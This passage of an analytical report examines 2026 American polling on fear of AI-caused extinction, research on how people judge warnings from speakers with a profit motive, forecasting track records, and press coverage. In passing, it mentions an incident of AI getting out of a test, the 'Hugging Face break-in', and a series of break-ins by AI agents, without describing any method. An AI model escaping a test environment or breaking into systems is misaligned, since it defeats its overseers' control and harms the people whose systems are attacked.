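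| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | Published by 16 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | See a risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

### Why do the figures run from 27% to 73%?

In the table, fear rises from 45% in April to 73% in September. Some of that rise may be real, but the questions differ too much to be sure.

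The most important difference is between being concerned about something and thinking it likely. People worry about house fires without expecting one. Hubinger, one of the best-known AI-risk advocates, put the risk at more than 10%. He would surely have told Quinnipiac that he was very concerned, but he might truthfully have said in The Argument's poll that extinction wasn't likely. A pollster who asked only about likelihood could have counted him as a sceptic.

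Small differences in wording also matter. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" human survival. Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with because something can threaten human survival without ending it.

The polls also treated undecided people differently. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only 2% gave no opinion in Quinnipiac's poll. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split like everyone else, its figure would have been about 54%. That accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two polls. The rest comes from wording, methods and whatever changed between April and September.

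Campaign groups sometimes ask strongly leading questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Sixty-three percent said yes and 17% said no, though it is hard to think of a powerful technology that nobody could use dangerously. Politico's poll also found 63%, but for a far more extreme outcome, so a reader who saw only the percentages could easily think the two polls measured the same fear.

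Some news reports made people sound more afraid than their answers showed. In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw a risk, but Common Dreams (2026) reported this as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Landymore (2026) reported it as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

The evidence suggests that about a quarter of American voters in mid-2026 thought extinction from AI was likely, while between just under half and three-quarters of adults thought the danger was worth worrying about.

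### How much does the worry matter to people?

Americans are less concerned about extinction than about several other AI risks. In its spring poll, YouGov found 18% very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about jobs. Even in late September, soon after Coxon's warning, Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

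Open-ended survey answers suggest the same thing. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common concern, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Only 9% mentioned AI taking over, and another 8% mentioned a lack of control over it. Because people gave these answers unprompted, they are better evidence of what comes to mind than answers to a question that mentions extinction. However, they predate Coxon's post by more than a year.

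In The Argument's poll, believing extinction was likely had little effect on people's political priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 27% thought extinction likely, Jain reports that 25% of voters thought so but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, which is hardly more than the share of other voters who named AI.

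The title of Jain's article says these voters "don't care", which is unfair to some of them. A voter may expect extinction to be a century away, or think no politician can prevent it, and so vote based on food prices instead. Others probably hadn't thought about it much before the pollster asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that their knowledge of AI was "broad, but not deep", and that 44% had used it minimally or not at all.

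Yet people's views of AI show some consistency. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between their two answers on how AI would affect the country, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second. Respondents also distinguished between uses of AI. In the spring, 57% expected it to help medical research, and in the summer only 6% expected it to help privacy.

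The public seems more worried when pollsters ask about control of AI instead of extinction. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver interviewed for the article, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, but he also mentioned *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that".

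As Theusch's remark illustrates, people had reasons to fear AI long before any company warned them. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a notable share of people's written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Films are a poor reason to believe in a danger, but critics who blame AI companies for the public's fear have to take into account that Hollywood spread it for decades.

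### Have the warnings divided liberals and conservatives?

The clearest long-term change is the rise in concern among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Until recently, Democrats and Republicans differed unusually little on AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans placed AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. A year later, the AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The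 surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't show exactly when the parties moved apart.

Democrats and Republicans seem to disagree more about regulating AI than about whether it will do harm. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. But 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 58% of Republicans. Some people were probably giving their opinion of President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, as much as their opinion of AI.

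Liberals became more worried but conservatives did not, so the public doesn't seem to simply accept alarming news. Conservatives had plenty of chances to hear the warnings, including from Senator Cruz, but many may have taken more notice of Trump and of David Sacks, who was calling the fear a panic. This suggests that people's existing loyalties affect how they respond to the warnings, which is neither simple gullibility nor careful judgement. YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it can't show how much of the rise among liberals came after Coxon's post.

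Quinnipiac asked in March 2026, and again in September after that month's warnings, whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The results hardly changed. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. The question didn't cover extinction, but if the public had panicked about AI, it would probably have become more pessimistic about both extinction and daily life.

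### Do people trust the leaders of AI companies?

A Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of respondents were worried about human survival and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This included 45% who had no trust at all, while only 3% had a lot.

Landymore interpreted Politico's poll as a sign that most Americans are "buying" what AI leaders say about their technology. Quinnipiac's two figures make that unlikely. If 73% of people are worried and 74% are distrustful, the two groups have to overlap, and simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible overlap:

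73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

At least 47% of Americans, give or take the poll's margin of error, both worry about survival and distrust AI companies' leaders. The real share is probably higher, because 47% assumes that everyone who isn't worried is distrustful. The 24% who have some or a lot of trust in those leaders can make up at most a third of the people who are worried. Most worried Americans have little or no trust in AI executives, so they can't be relying on it.

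This is strong evidence against the idea that the public takes chief executives at their word, but it doesn't show that the warnings had no influence. People can distrust Amodei and still be alarmed when he says his product might kill people, because that seems an odd thing to admit about something he sells. They may also have heard the same warning from Geoffrey Hinton or a relative who works in software. Distrust may also make some people more afraid, because a dangerous machine is more frightening when they think the people controlling it are reckless.

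Quinnipiac's question also leaves "trust" undefined. Some people may have meant that AI executives lie, others that they are greedy, incompetent or too powerful. Two other surveys give some idea of the reasons for these answers. In YouGov's spring poll, 74% were concerned about technology companies becoming too powerful. Eom and colleagues found that only 29% agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest, while 42% disagreed.

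The public hasn't accepted the industry's optimistic claims about AI either. Pew surveyed more than 1,000 AI experts alongside the public, and 74% of the experts thought AI was very likely to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public (Wiblin). Three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally, but only a quarter of the public did. If people believed whatever insiders told them, they would be much more hopeful. The public could still be making the opposite mistake by believing insiders only when the news is bad.

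### Have people accepted that AI is powerful?

Distrusting executives only partly protects people from the sales pitch that critics describe, because a person can dislike a company and still think its product is enormously powerful.

Americans didn't seem to think AI was very powerful in the spring of 2026. YouGov asked them how AI compared with professionals in various kinds of work, and how it would compare in a decade. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than the professionals.

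| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The differences between the columns are too small to mean much. In effect, the public expected AI to make hardly any progress in ten years. The companies predict, and AI-risk advocates fear, much faster progress. In the same poll, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, which means many people must be worried about a technology they don't expect to run a business well.

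One explanation is that people think of today's chatbots when pollsters ask about software and of films when they ask about extinction. Another is that people may expect superhuman AI, but not soon. When YouGov asked whether AI would *eventually* become more intelligent than people, 54% said that it already was or that this was at least somewhat likely. Someone who expects superhuman AI in fifty years can fear it and give low scores for the next ten years without contradicting themselves.

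By April 2026, after several years of warnings, most Americans still didn't believe that AI was about to outperform skilled workers. The September warnings may have changed that. The poll also provides little information about investors and executives, who can do more than the average citizen to make AI companies rich.

### What about scientists and campaigners?

Pollsters ask about company leaders far more often than about the other people who give warnings. No major poll seems to have asked how much people trust Coxon, Yoshua Bengio or ControlAI. This gap is serious because critics make different accusations against each kind of speaker, and the 74% who distrust company leaders may feel differently about a professor or someone who has just resigned.

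The closest evidence concerns AI scientists in general. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, Dror Walter and colleagues compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists as a whole. They asked separately about several parts of a scientist's reputation, including whether scientists are prudent and whether they keep their biases out of their work. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than the other groups, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence and thought their work was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were less politically divided than views of climate scientists.

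Thinking that AI scientists are imprudent is different from thinking that they lie. Someone who thinks they are careless has little reason to dismiss them when they say their work is dangerous, and may readily believe them. But "AI scientists" includes people who build AI, people who warn about it and people who do both, so Walter and colleagues' results can't show whether Bengio gains or loses credibility by speaking out.

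Nearly all of this evidence is also American, and Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey in 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Neither that survey nor the Seismic Foundation's European ones shows whether South Koreans or Poles think American executives are exaggerating.

### Do people think the warnings are hype?

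There is very little evidence about how the public sees the motives of people who give the warnings. The closest and most often cited figure is Pew's finding that 21% of Americans think AI has been made out to be a bigger deal than it is.

The figure comes from the June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew Research Center asked the 4,831 who had heard at least a little about AI whether, thinking about everything they had heard and read, AI had been made a bigger deal than it really is, made a smaller deal than it really is, or described about right. Of this group, 22% chose "bigger", and 38% chose each of the other answers. As shares of all adults, including those who had heard nothing about AI, the figures were 21%, 36% and 36%.

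Yam correctly told Wiblin that the smallest group had said AI was overhyped. But the question was about AI in general, and people could choose "bigger deal" for opposite reasons. A programmer who thinks chatbots are useless would choose it, and so would an enthusiast who thinks the dangers are exaggerated. "Smaller deal" is just as ambiguous, because it could come from someone who expects extinction or someone who expects a cure for cancer. Pew also didn't ask why AI had been exaggerated, or by whom, and a person can think that journalists exaggerated without suspecting a company of planning it.

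Pew also asked people who rated AI's risks as low to explain why in their own words. Their answers could have been better evidence, since they could say that the warnings were marketing. But only 119 people qualified, and Pew considered that too few to analyse.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) also examines why people reject the warnings. It concerns the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published in May of that year. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The group then recruited 1,101 more people through Prolific and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, with some answers able to count in more than one.

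| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Hype, profit and publicity don't appear among the reasons. A few people called the risk "overblown" or "massively exaggerated", but none of the comments Rethink Priorities quotes accuse anybody of exaggerating for money. Even the science-fiction group, about ten people, blamed films. The most common objection was about priorities, and several people said they would rather spend the effort on climate change. Many of them disputed the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and might still have supported some action on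 AI.

This is decent evidence that ordinary sceptics weren't thinking about sales pitches in 2023, but it has weaknesses. The sample wasn't nationally representative. The statement names no company, so people had little reason to think about who had signed it. People's explanations can also be rationalisations, as the report acknowledges. Most importantly, the exercise took place before the accusations of fear marketing in September 2026. If it were repeated after them, it might produce many comments about Anthropic's share sale.

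Business leaders, who might buy AI, gave a similar impression in 2023. Reason reports that most of the 119 people surveyed at a Yale summit for chief executives that June said the risks of AI were not overstated, and 42% said it could destroy humanity within five to ten years. But the guests at one event can't represent business as a whole, and this survey also didn't cover the motives of the people giving the warnings.

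Pollsters could fill the gap fairly cheaply. They could ask one randomly chosen group whether AI company leaders who warn about extinction mostly believe it, mostly say it to help their companies, or do both, and ask other groups the same question about former employees, university scientists and campaigners. The "both" option is for anyone who agrees with Serazio. The poll would also need to ask whether respondents think the danger is real. Otherwise critics would probably count everyone who answered "to help their companies" as a sceptic, though some of those respondents may be as frightened as Coxon.

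## How do people judge a warning from someone who may profit from it?

People usually trust speakers less when they think those speakers stand to gain, and more when speaking out seems to hurt the speakers' own interests. Psychologists have studied both reactions for decades, mostly with salespeople, politicians and fictional characters. An AI company's warning is hard to judge because it can look like an admission that the product is dangerous or a boast that it is powerful. No experiment seems to have tested how people react when a company warns that its own AI could kill them.

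### What makes people suspicious?

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored "persuasion knowledge", which is what ordinary people know about persuaders' motives and tactics and use to judge a message. In their model, a shopper who hears a compliment from a salesman may recognise it as a tactic, work out what he wants, decide whether the tactic is fair, and then choose how to respond. Recognising his motive doesn't oblige her to reject the message, so she might walk out, or she might enjoy the compliment and buy the coat anyway.

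People don't always notice that someone giving a warning may profit from it. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on consumer research, summarises work by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, who found that noticing a motive depends on how easily it comes to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. Coxon posted his warning weeks before Anthropic's share sale, so a financial motive came to mind very easily. Someone scrolling quickly might still have missed it until they reached the replies.

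*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, pooled earlier studies. In most of them, persuasion knowledge made people resist more and think less of what the marketer was doing, but the results varied considerably, so an average from advertising would be a poor guide to how people respond to an essay about extinction. *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (2022), also by Eisend and Tarrahi, found a nonlinear relationship between marketers' actions and persuasion knowledge, so a pushier tactic doesn't always make people proportionately more suspicious.

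Telling people about a motive can be enough to make them trust a message less. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) combined 57 data sets in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that disclosing a sponsor lowered both credibility and people's opinion of the brand.

People can also see a motive that isn't there. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, count people's assumptions about marketers' goals as persuasion knowledge, and those assumptions can be false. Across three studies, *Lay Theories of Manipulation* found that consumers with a strong need to make sense of events detected persuasion both where it existed and where it didn't. Someone who sees a marketing plan behind a resignation may be unusually alert or finding a pattern in a coincidence.

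### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues asked people to read arguments about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Readers took his argument for stronger courts more seriously because they couldn't explain it by self-interest.

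Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken investigated this reasoning in a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. In a speech, a lawyer running for mayor argued that a company polluting a river should change its waste disposal at once, despite the financial risk. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied what participants knew about his audience, which consisted either of company workers or of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

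Participants who heard an environmentalist's lawyer take the environmentalist side thought he was sincere but that his background had distorted his view. Those who heard him tell environmentalists what they wanted to hear thought he was insincere. The researchers called the first suspicion a knowledge bias and the second a reporting bias. Both made him less persuasive than a speaker who took a position participants didn't expect.

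Critics of AI-risk warnings allege both reporting bias and knowledge bias, often without distinguishing them. Those who think Amodei exaggerates for investors are alleging a reporting bias, while those who think Anthropic's staff have spent too long among people who fear AI are alleging a knowledge bias. Evidence that the staff are sincere would not rebut the second charge. Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested makes a reporting bias less likely, but he could still have a knowledge bias.

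Wood then ran her own experiment, in which 288 students read interviews with a man about free speech and about pornography on campus. When his view on pornography didn't fit his view on free speech, students rated him as less biased and thought the facts had influenced him more. They considered him equally sincere either way. The effect on their own opinions was weak, and the thesis contradicts itself about the direction. The predictable speaker changed more minds according to the results section, but fewer according to the discussion. So the experiment is decent evidence that people see a surprising speaker as less biased, but poor evidence that he persuades them.

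Students also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. Wood thinks once they had decided he was unbiased, they felt less need to examine what he said. If so, a confession can win trust partly by discouraging scrutiny, which would help a speaker who faked one. But students remembered more from a surprising speaker in an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken, which used topics that mattered more to them, such as their future job market. Readers who think AI might kill them presumably also have a reason to pay attention.

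It may also matter whose interest the speaker goes against. Petty, Fleming and colleagues argue in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* that people relax their scrutiny only when a speaker goes against the speaker's own interest. When a speaker goes against their group's interest, the surprise makes people examine the arguments more closely. If this applies to companies, readers might examine Hubinger's warning more closely than Coxon's, because Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and risked embarrassing it, whereas Coxon gave up his own shares.

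### Biased but honest

Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed in 2020 that people can consider a speaker biased without considering him dishonest. In one of their experiments, which Courthouse News describes, 169 undergraduates read a fictional story about aid workers deciding where to send help. One worker recommended a place, and some of the students learned that he had once worked there. Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own* reports that these students considered him biased but still trustworthy, expert and likable. They also found his recommendation less credible.

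Wallace compares Roger to a grandmother who says that her grandson is the best soccer player around. Nobody believes her, even though they don't think she is lying. Whether AI executives "really believe" their warnings therefore matters less than it seems, since a listener can accept that they do and still discount what they say.

Honesty does matter when a speaker changes sides. Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* describes a further study, unpublished at the time, in which changing position made a biased source more credible but did not help a dishonest one. Wallace reasons that an honest partisan must have met strong evidence to change their mind. For example, Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing AI, then said in 2023 that he had come to think it could surpass people much sooner than he had expected. His change of mind should make him more credible to someone who thought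 he was biased in AI's favour, but not to someone who thinks he says whatever suits him.

### Confession or boast?

Suppose a chief executive announces that his company's next model could escape human control. One listener thinks this will scare customers and attract regulators. She sees the executive as arguing against his own interest, like a criminal calling for stronger courts, and trusts him more than she would a typical expert. Another listener thinks the warning will excite investors, which would serve the executive's interests, so he trusts the executive less. Neither listener needs to know anything about AI to make these judgments. They disagree about how the warning affects the company's finances, and since the evidence on that is thin, both can be reasonable.

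Optimistic promises are easier to judge because everyone can see how the company gains. The research firm Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script and found that respondents did not believe many of its claims about rapidly improving health (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). A warning doesn't look like an advertisement, so it may arouse less suspicion than a promise. This is the best psychological argument for the critics' theory, but one would expect honest warnings to get the same reaction.

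Listeners can judge the warning better by dividing it into separate claims. A company flatters itself when it says its models will soon be extraordinarily capable, but it is embarrassing to admit that it doesn't know how to control them. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan for aligning superintelligence therefore deserves more trust than a prediction that superintelligence is coming. The admission still presupposes that prediction, though, so the prediction needs evidence of its own.

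Disbelief can also cause suspicion. Psychologists have usually studied how a speaker's reputation affects belief in the message, but *The Bi-directional Relationship* (Collins et al., 2018) also examines how the message affects the speaker's reputation. People think less of someone who makes a claim they find absurd. Someone who already considers extinction from AI ridiculous will naturally look for another reason why an intelligent person would predict it, and money is an obvious one. They may then call the warning marketing because of their prior view of AI, without examining the company's incentives.

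The suspicion may not last either. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people the same articles under the names of trusted and distrusted sources. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but after a month the difference had largely disappeared, apparently because people still remembered the claims but were less likely to connect them with the source. Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions. Where it occurs, a reader who dismissed Coxon's post as a stunt in September might remember by November only that someone at Anthropic expected AI to kill everyone.

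### Experiments that change who is speaking

To test any of this on AI, researchers need to keep a message the same and change who gives it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans. Participants read either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the effect they expected AI to have, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's.

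| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message had a large effect, while the speaker affected only one of the outcomes the researchers measured, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge. The bad news also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although the text was only about the environment.

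But neither the scientist nor the journalist was selling AI. The results suggest that people don't care much about job titles when nobody has an obvious stake, but are weak evidence of how people would treat a chief executive. The study was also about electricity use, which is much less frightening than extinction.

Other experiments have used warnings of catastrophe, but changed the words along with the speaker:

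- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an article from *WIRED* that didn't mention existential risk. Aschenbrenner's passage was a vivid scenario, while Joy's was mostly about other technologies. If one passage worked better, nobody could tell whether the author or the argument was responsible.
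- *Paper Summary* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. After seeing one news item or video about AI and extinction, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware of the risk. The items included a video of Elon Musk, who had an AI business to promote, and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking, who didn't, but they differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

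*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes closest so far to testing this question. In its second study, some participants received a general warning before talking to a chatbot that would try to change their views, while others also learned the chatbot's specific motives. Researchers could adapt this by showing everyone the same extinction warning, attributing it to an executive, a departing employee or a professor, and telling half of them about a coming share sale. They should then ask separately how dangerous and how powerful people think AI is, because if the critics are right, a warning can make AI seem more powerful even to people who distrust the speaker.

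### Why this danger frightens people whoever describes it

Some hazards alarm people with little prompting from a trusted speaker. From the 1970s onward, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and skiing. Dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the pattern in the ratings. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both, and ordinary people's sense of risk followed dread more closely than it followed the number of deaths.

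An AI that escapes control and kills everyone would presumably score near the top on both qualities. This helps explain why most Americans worry about the dangers AI executives describe even though they distrust the executives. Dread can also be a reasonable response to a danger that has not yet killed many people. In 1960, a count of past deaths would have made nuclear war look like a minor hazard.

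In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and others proposed a theory of how fear spreads, called the social amplification of risk. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of a hazard and make it seem more or less serious. The reaction can do more damage than the original event, through lost sales, lawsuits or new laws. The theory also covers hazards that receive too little attention, so a critic who says that society has amplified the risk from AI still has to show that the fear exceeds the danger.

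Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied the idea to AI in 2019. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarises Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements make people more aware of certain threats, and that the perception of existential risk may owe more to what experts say than to actual incidents. That was a fair description in 2019, but the Hugging Face break-in has since given people at least one real incident of AI getting out of a test. The lack of incidents was never strong evidence about extinction, because extinction can happen only once.

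Brauner and colleagues used Slovic's method to study AI. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios from a set of 71, including "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Experts who warn about AI therefore disagree with what their profession usually thinks, although most of the scenarios were far milder than extinction.

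Brauner and colleagues also cite a long-standing finding that people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as less beneficial. This counts against the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch, because fear of AI should make it less attractive to ordinary customers. Investors may think differently, because they can consider a technology bad for the world but good for its shareholders.

### How much should a profit motive count?

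Psychology describes how people react to a speaker's motive, and probability theory can show how they should react. The following numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the real danger from AI.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. In 1,000 imaginary worlds that look the same to her, AI is dangerous in 100 and safe in 900. A speaker with nothing to gain warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. He warns in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 90 of the safe ones. If the listener hears him warn, she is in one of those 180 worlds, and half of them are dangerous, so her estimate should rise from 10% to 50%.

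Now suppose he profits from warnings, and so warns in 60% of the safe worlds. He then gives 540 false warnings along with the same 90 true ones, so her belief should rise only to 90 in 630, or about 14%. If he would warn in 90% of the safe worlds, she learns nothing from his warning and her belief should stay at 10%.

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning |
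|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Profits from warning | 90% | 60% | About 14% |
| Warns whatever the truth | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 2% | About 63% |

The last row represents the confession, in which a company expects to lose money by warning. Such a company will often keep quiet even if the danger is real, but it will hardly ever raise a false alarm, so its rare warnings are the most convincing. The gap between 14% and 63% comes entirely from the listener's assumptions about the speaker's incentives.

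The warning doesn't push belief below 10% in any of these cases. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker warned *more* often when AI is safe. A cynic could argue that companies with dangerous products hide the danger, as the oil companies did, and that only companies with harmless products brag about danger. This view is coherent, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that AI companies profit from fear, and it needs its own evidence.

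A suspicious listener can also look for another speaker. Suppose a professor with nothing to gain also warns of the danger after the profiting executive does. She would warn in 81 of the 90 dangerous worlds that remain and 54 of the 540 safe ones, which brings the listener's belief in the danger to 60%. This works only if she reached her own conclusion, because a warning that relies on what the executive said adds very little.

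Bias is also less of a problem when listeners know its size. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's expertise, meaning how closely its reports follow the truth, from its bias, meaning how far they tend to miss in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased but still useful, because the user can subtract two kilos. To correct for an AI executive's bias in the same way, a listener would need a record of the executive's earlier claims that can now be checked.

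### Have company leaders been right about AI's progress?

Predictions about what AI will be able to do have a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

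Some of the forecasts missed by a wide margin. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

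Todd has a stake in this because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and because critics had accused him of falling for executives' hype. But he also gives his own forecasting a low score. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

The executives do worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August it had settled five well-known predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This conflicts with Todd's assessment less than it seems to, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the Ledger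 but as a near-success for Todd. Five well-known predictions are also a very small sample.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* complicates Todd's claim. In the survey it examined, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, though the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. So outsiders weren't always far behind, at least over a single year.

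On balance, people who ignored AI executives' forecasts because of the executives' motives made a worse mistake than people who believed the forecasts but expected them to come true later. A commenter on Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, wrote of AI chief executives, "It's their job to overhype", and compared them to the heads of crypto and tobacco companies. The commenter was right about the motive, but it was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

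Todd's scoring helps answer one part of the sales-pitch accusation, the claim that companies invent their products' power, but it doesn't show that executives are right about extinction. His comparison covers benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, which people can check within months. Company leaders have an advantage on these because they see unreleased models and decide what to build next. Whether a much more capable AI would kill people also depends on its goals, its safeguards and what governments do, so an executive can know how good the next model is at mathematics and still have little idea whether anyone will be able to control its successors.

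## Do journalists pass on the warnings without checking them?

Reporters can question a departing AI researcher or a chief executive in a way that readers can't. Critics say few did so in September 2026, and they name some good questions that reporters should have asked. But the critics rely on examples rather than counts of articles, and some were careless about facts themselves. Studies of earlier coverage suggest that the press was relying heavily on AI companies years before extinction became a big story.

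### The questions critics wanted answered

Jones wanted reporters to ask how AI would wipe out humanity and what evidence there was for it. He writes that some interviewers simply "stood aghast" while Coxon talked. He also lists failed predictions from the technology industry, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years. Reporters could have mentioned these, but AI leaders' failed predictions would have been more relevant, such as Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Jones himself worries that AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that constant exaggeration makes these risks harder to take seriously.

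Bode objects that reporters ignored politics. Coxon's warning followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, and Bode thinks reporters should have mentioned that the Trump administration had fired officials responsible for American cybersecurity. This is a good point, because the same AI is more dangerous when defences are weak. Bode also complains that nobody asked Coxon whom he had voted for. Coxon's vote has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but an interviewer could fairly have asked why he trusts alarming forecasts about AI but not about the climate. On Fox News, he had suggested that Trump could make a good deal with China, and agreed with Trump that people had overplayed global-warming "doomsday scenarios".

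In France, Prévost's *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all", 2026) described the coverage as a media panic that delighted the industry. He put quotation marks around "whistleblower" and "civilisation", the second of which referred to the machines behind a hack. Both words are questionable. A whistleblower normally reveals something that an organisation has hidden, whereas Coxon mostly made a forecast and described his colleagues' beliefs. "Civilisation" makes many software agents sound like a people.

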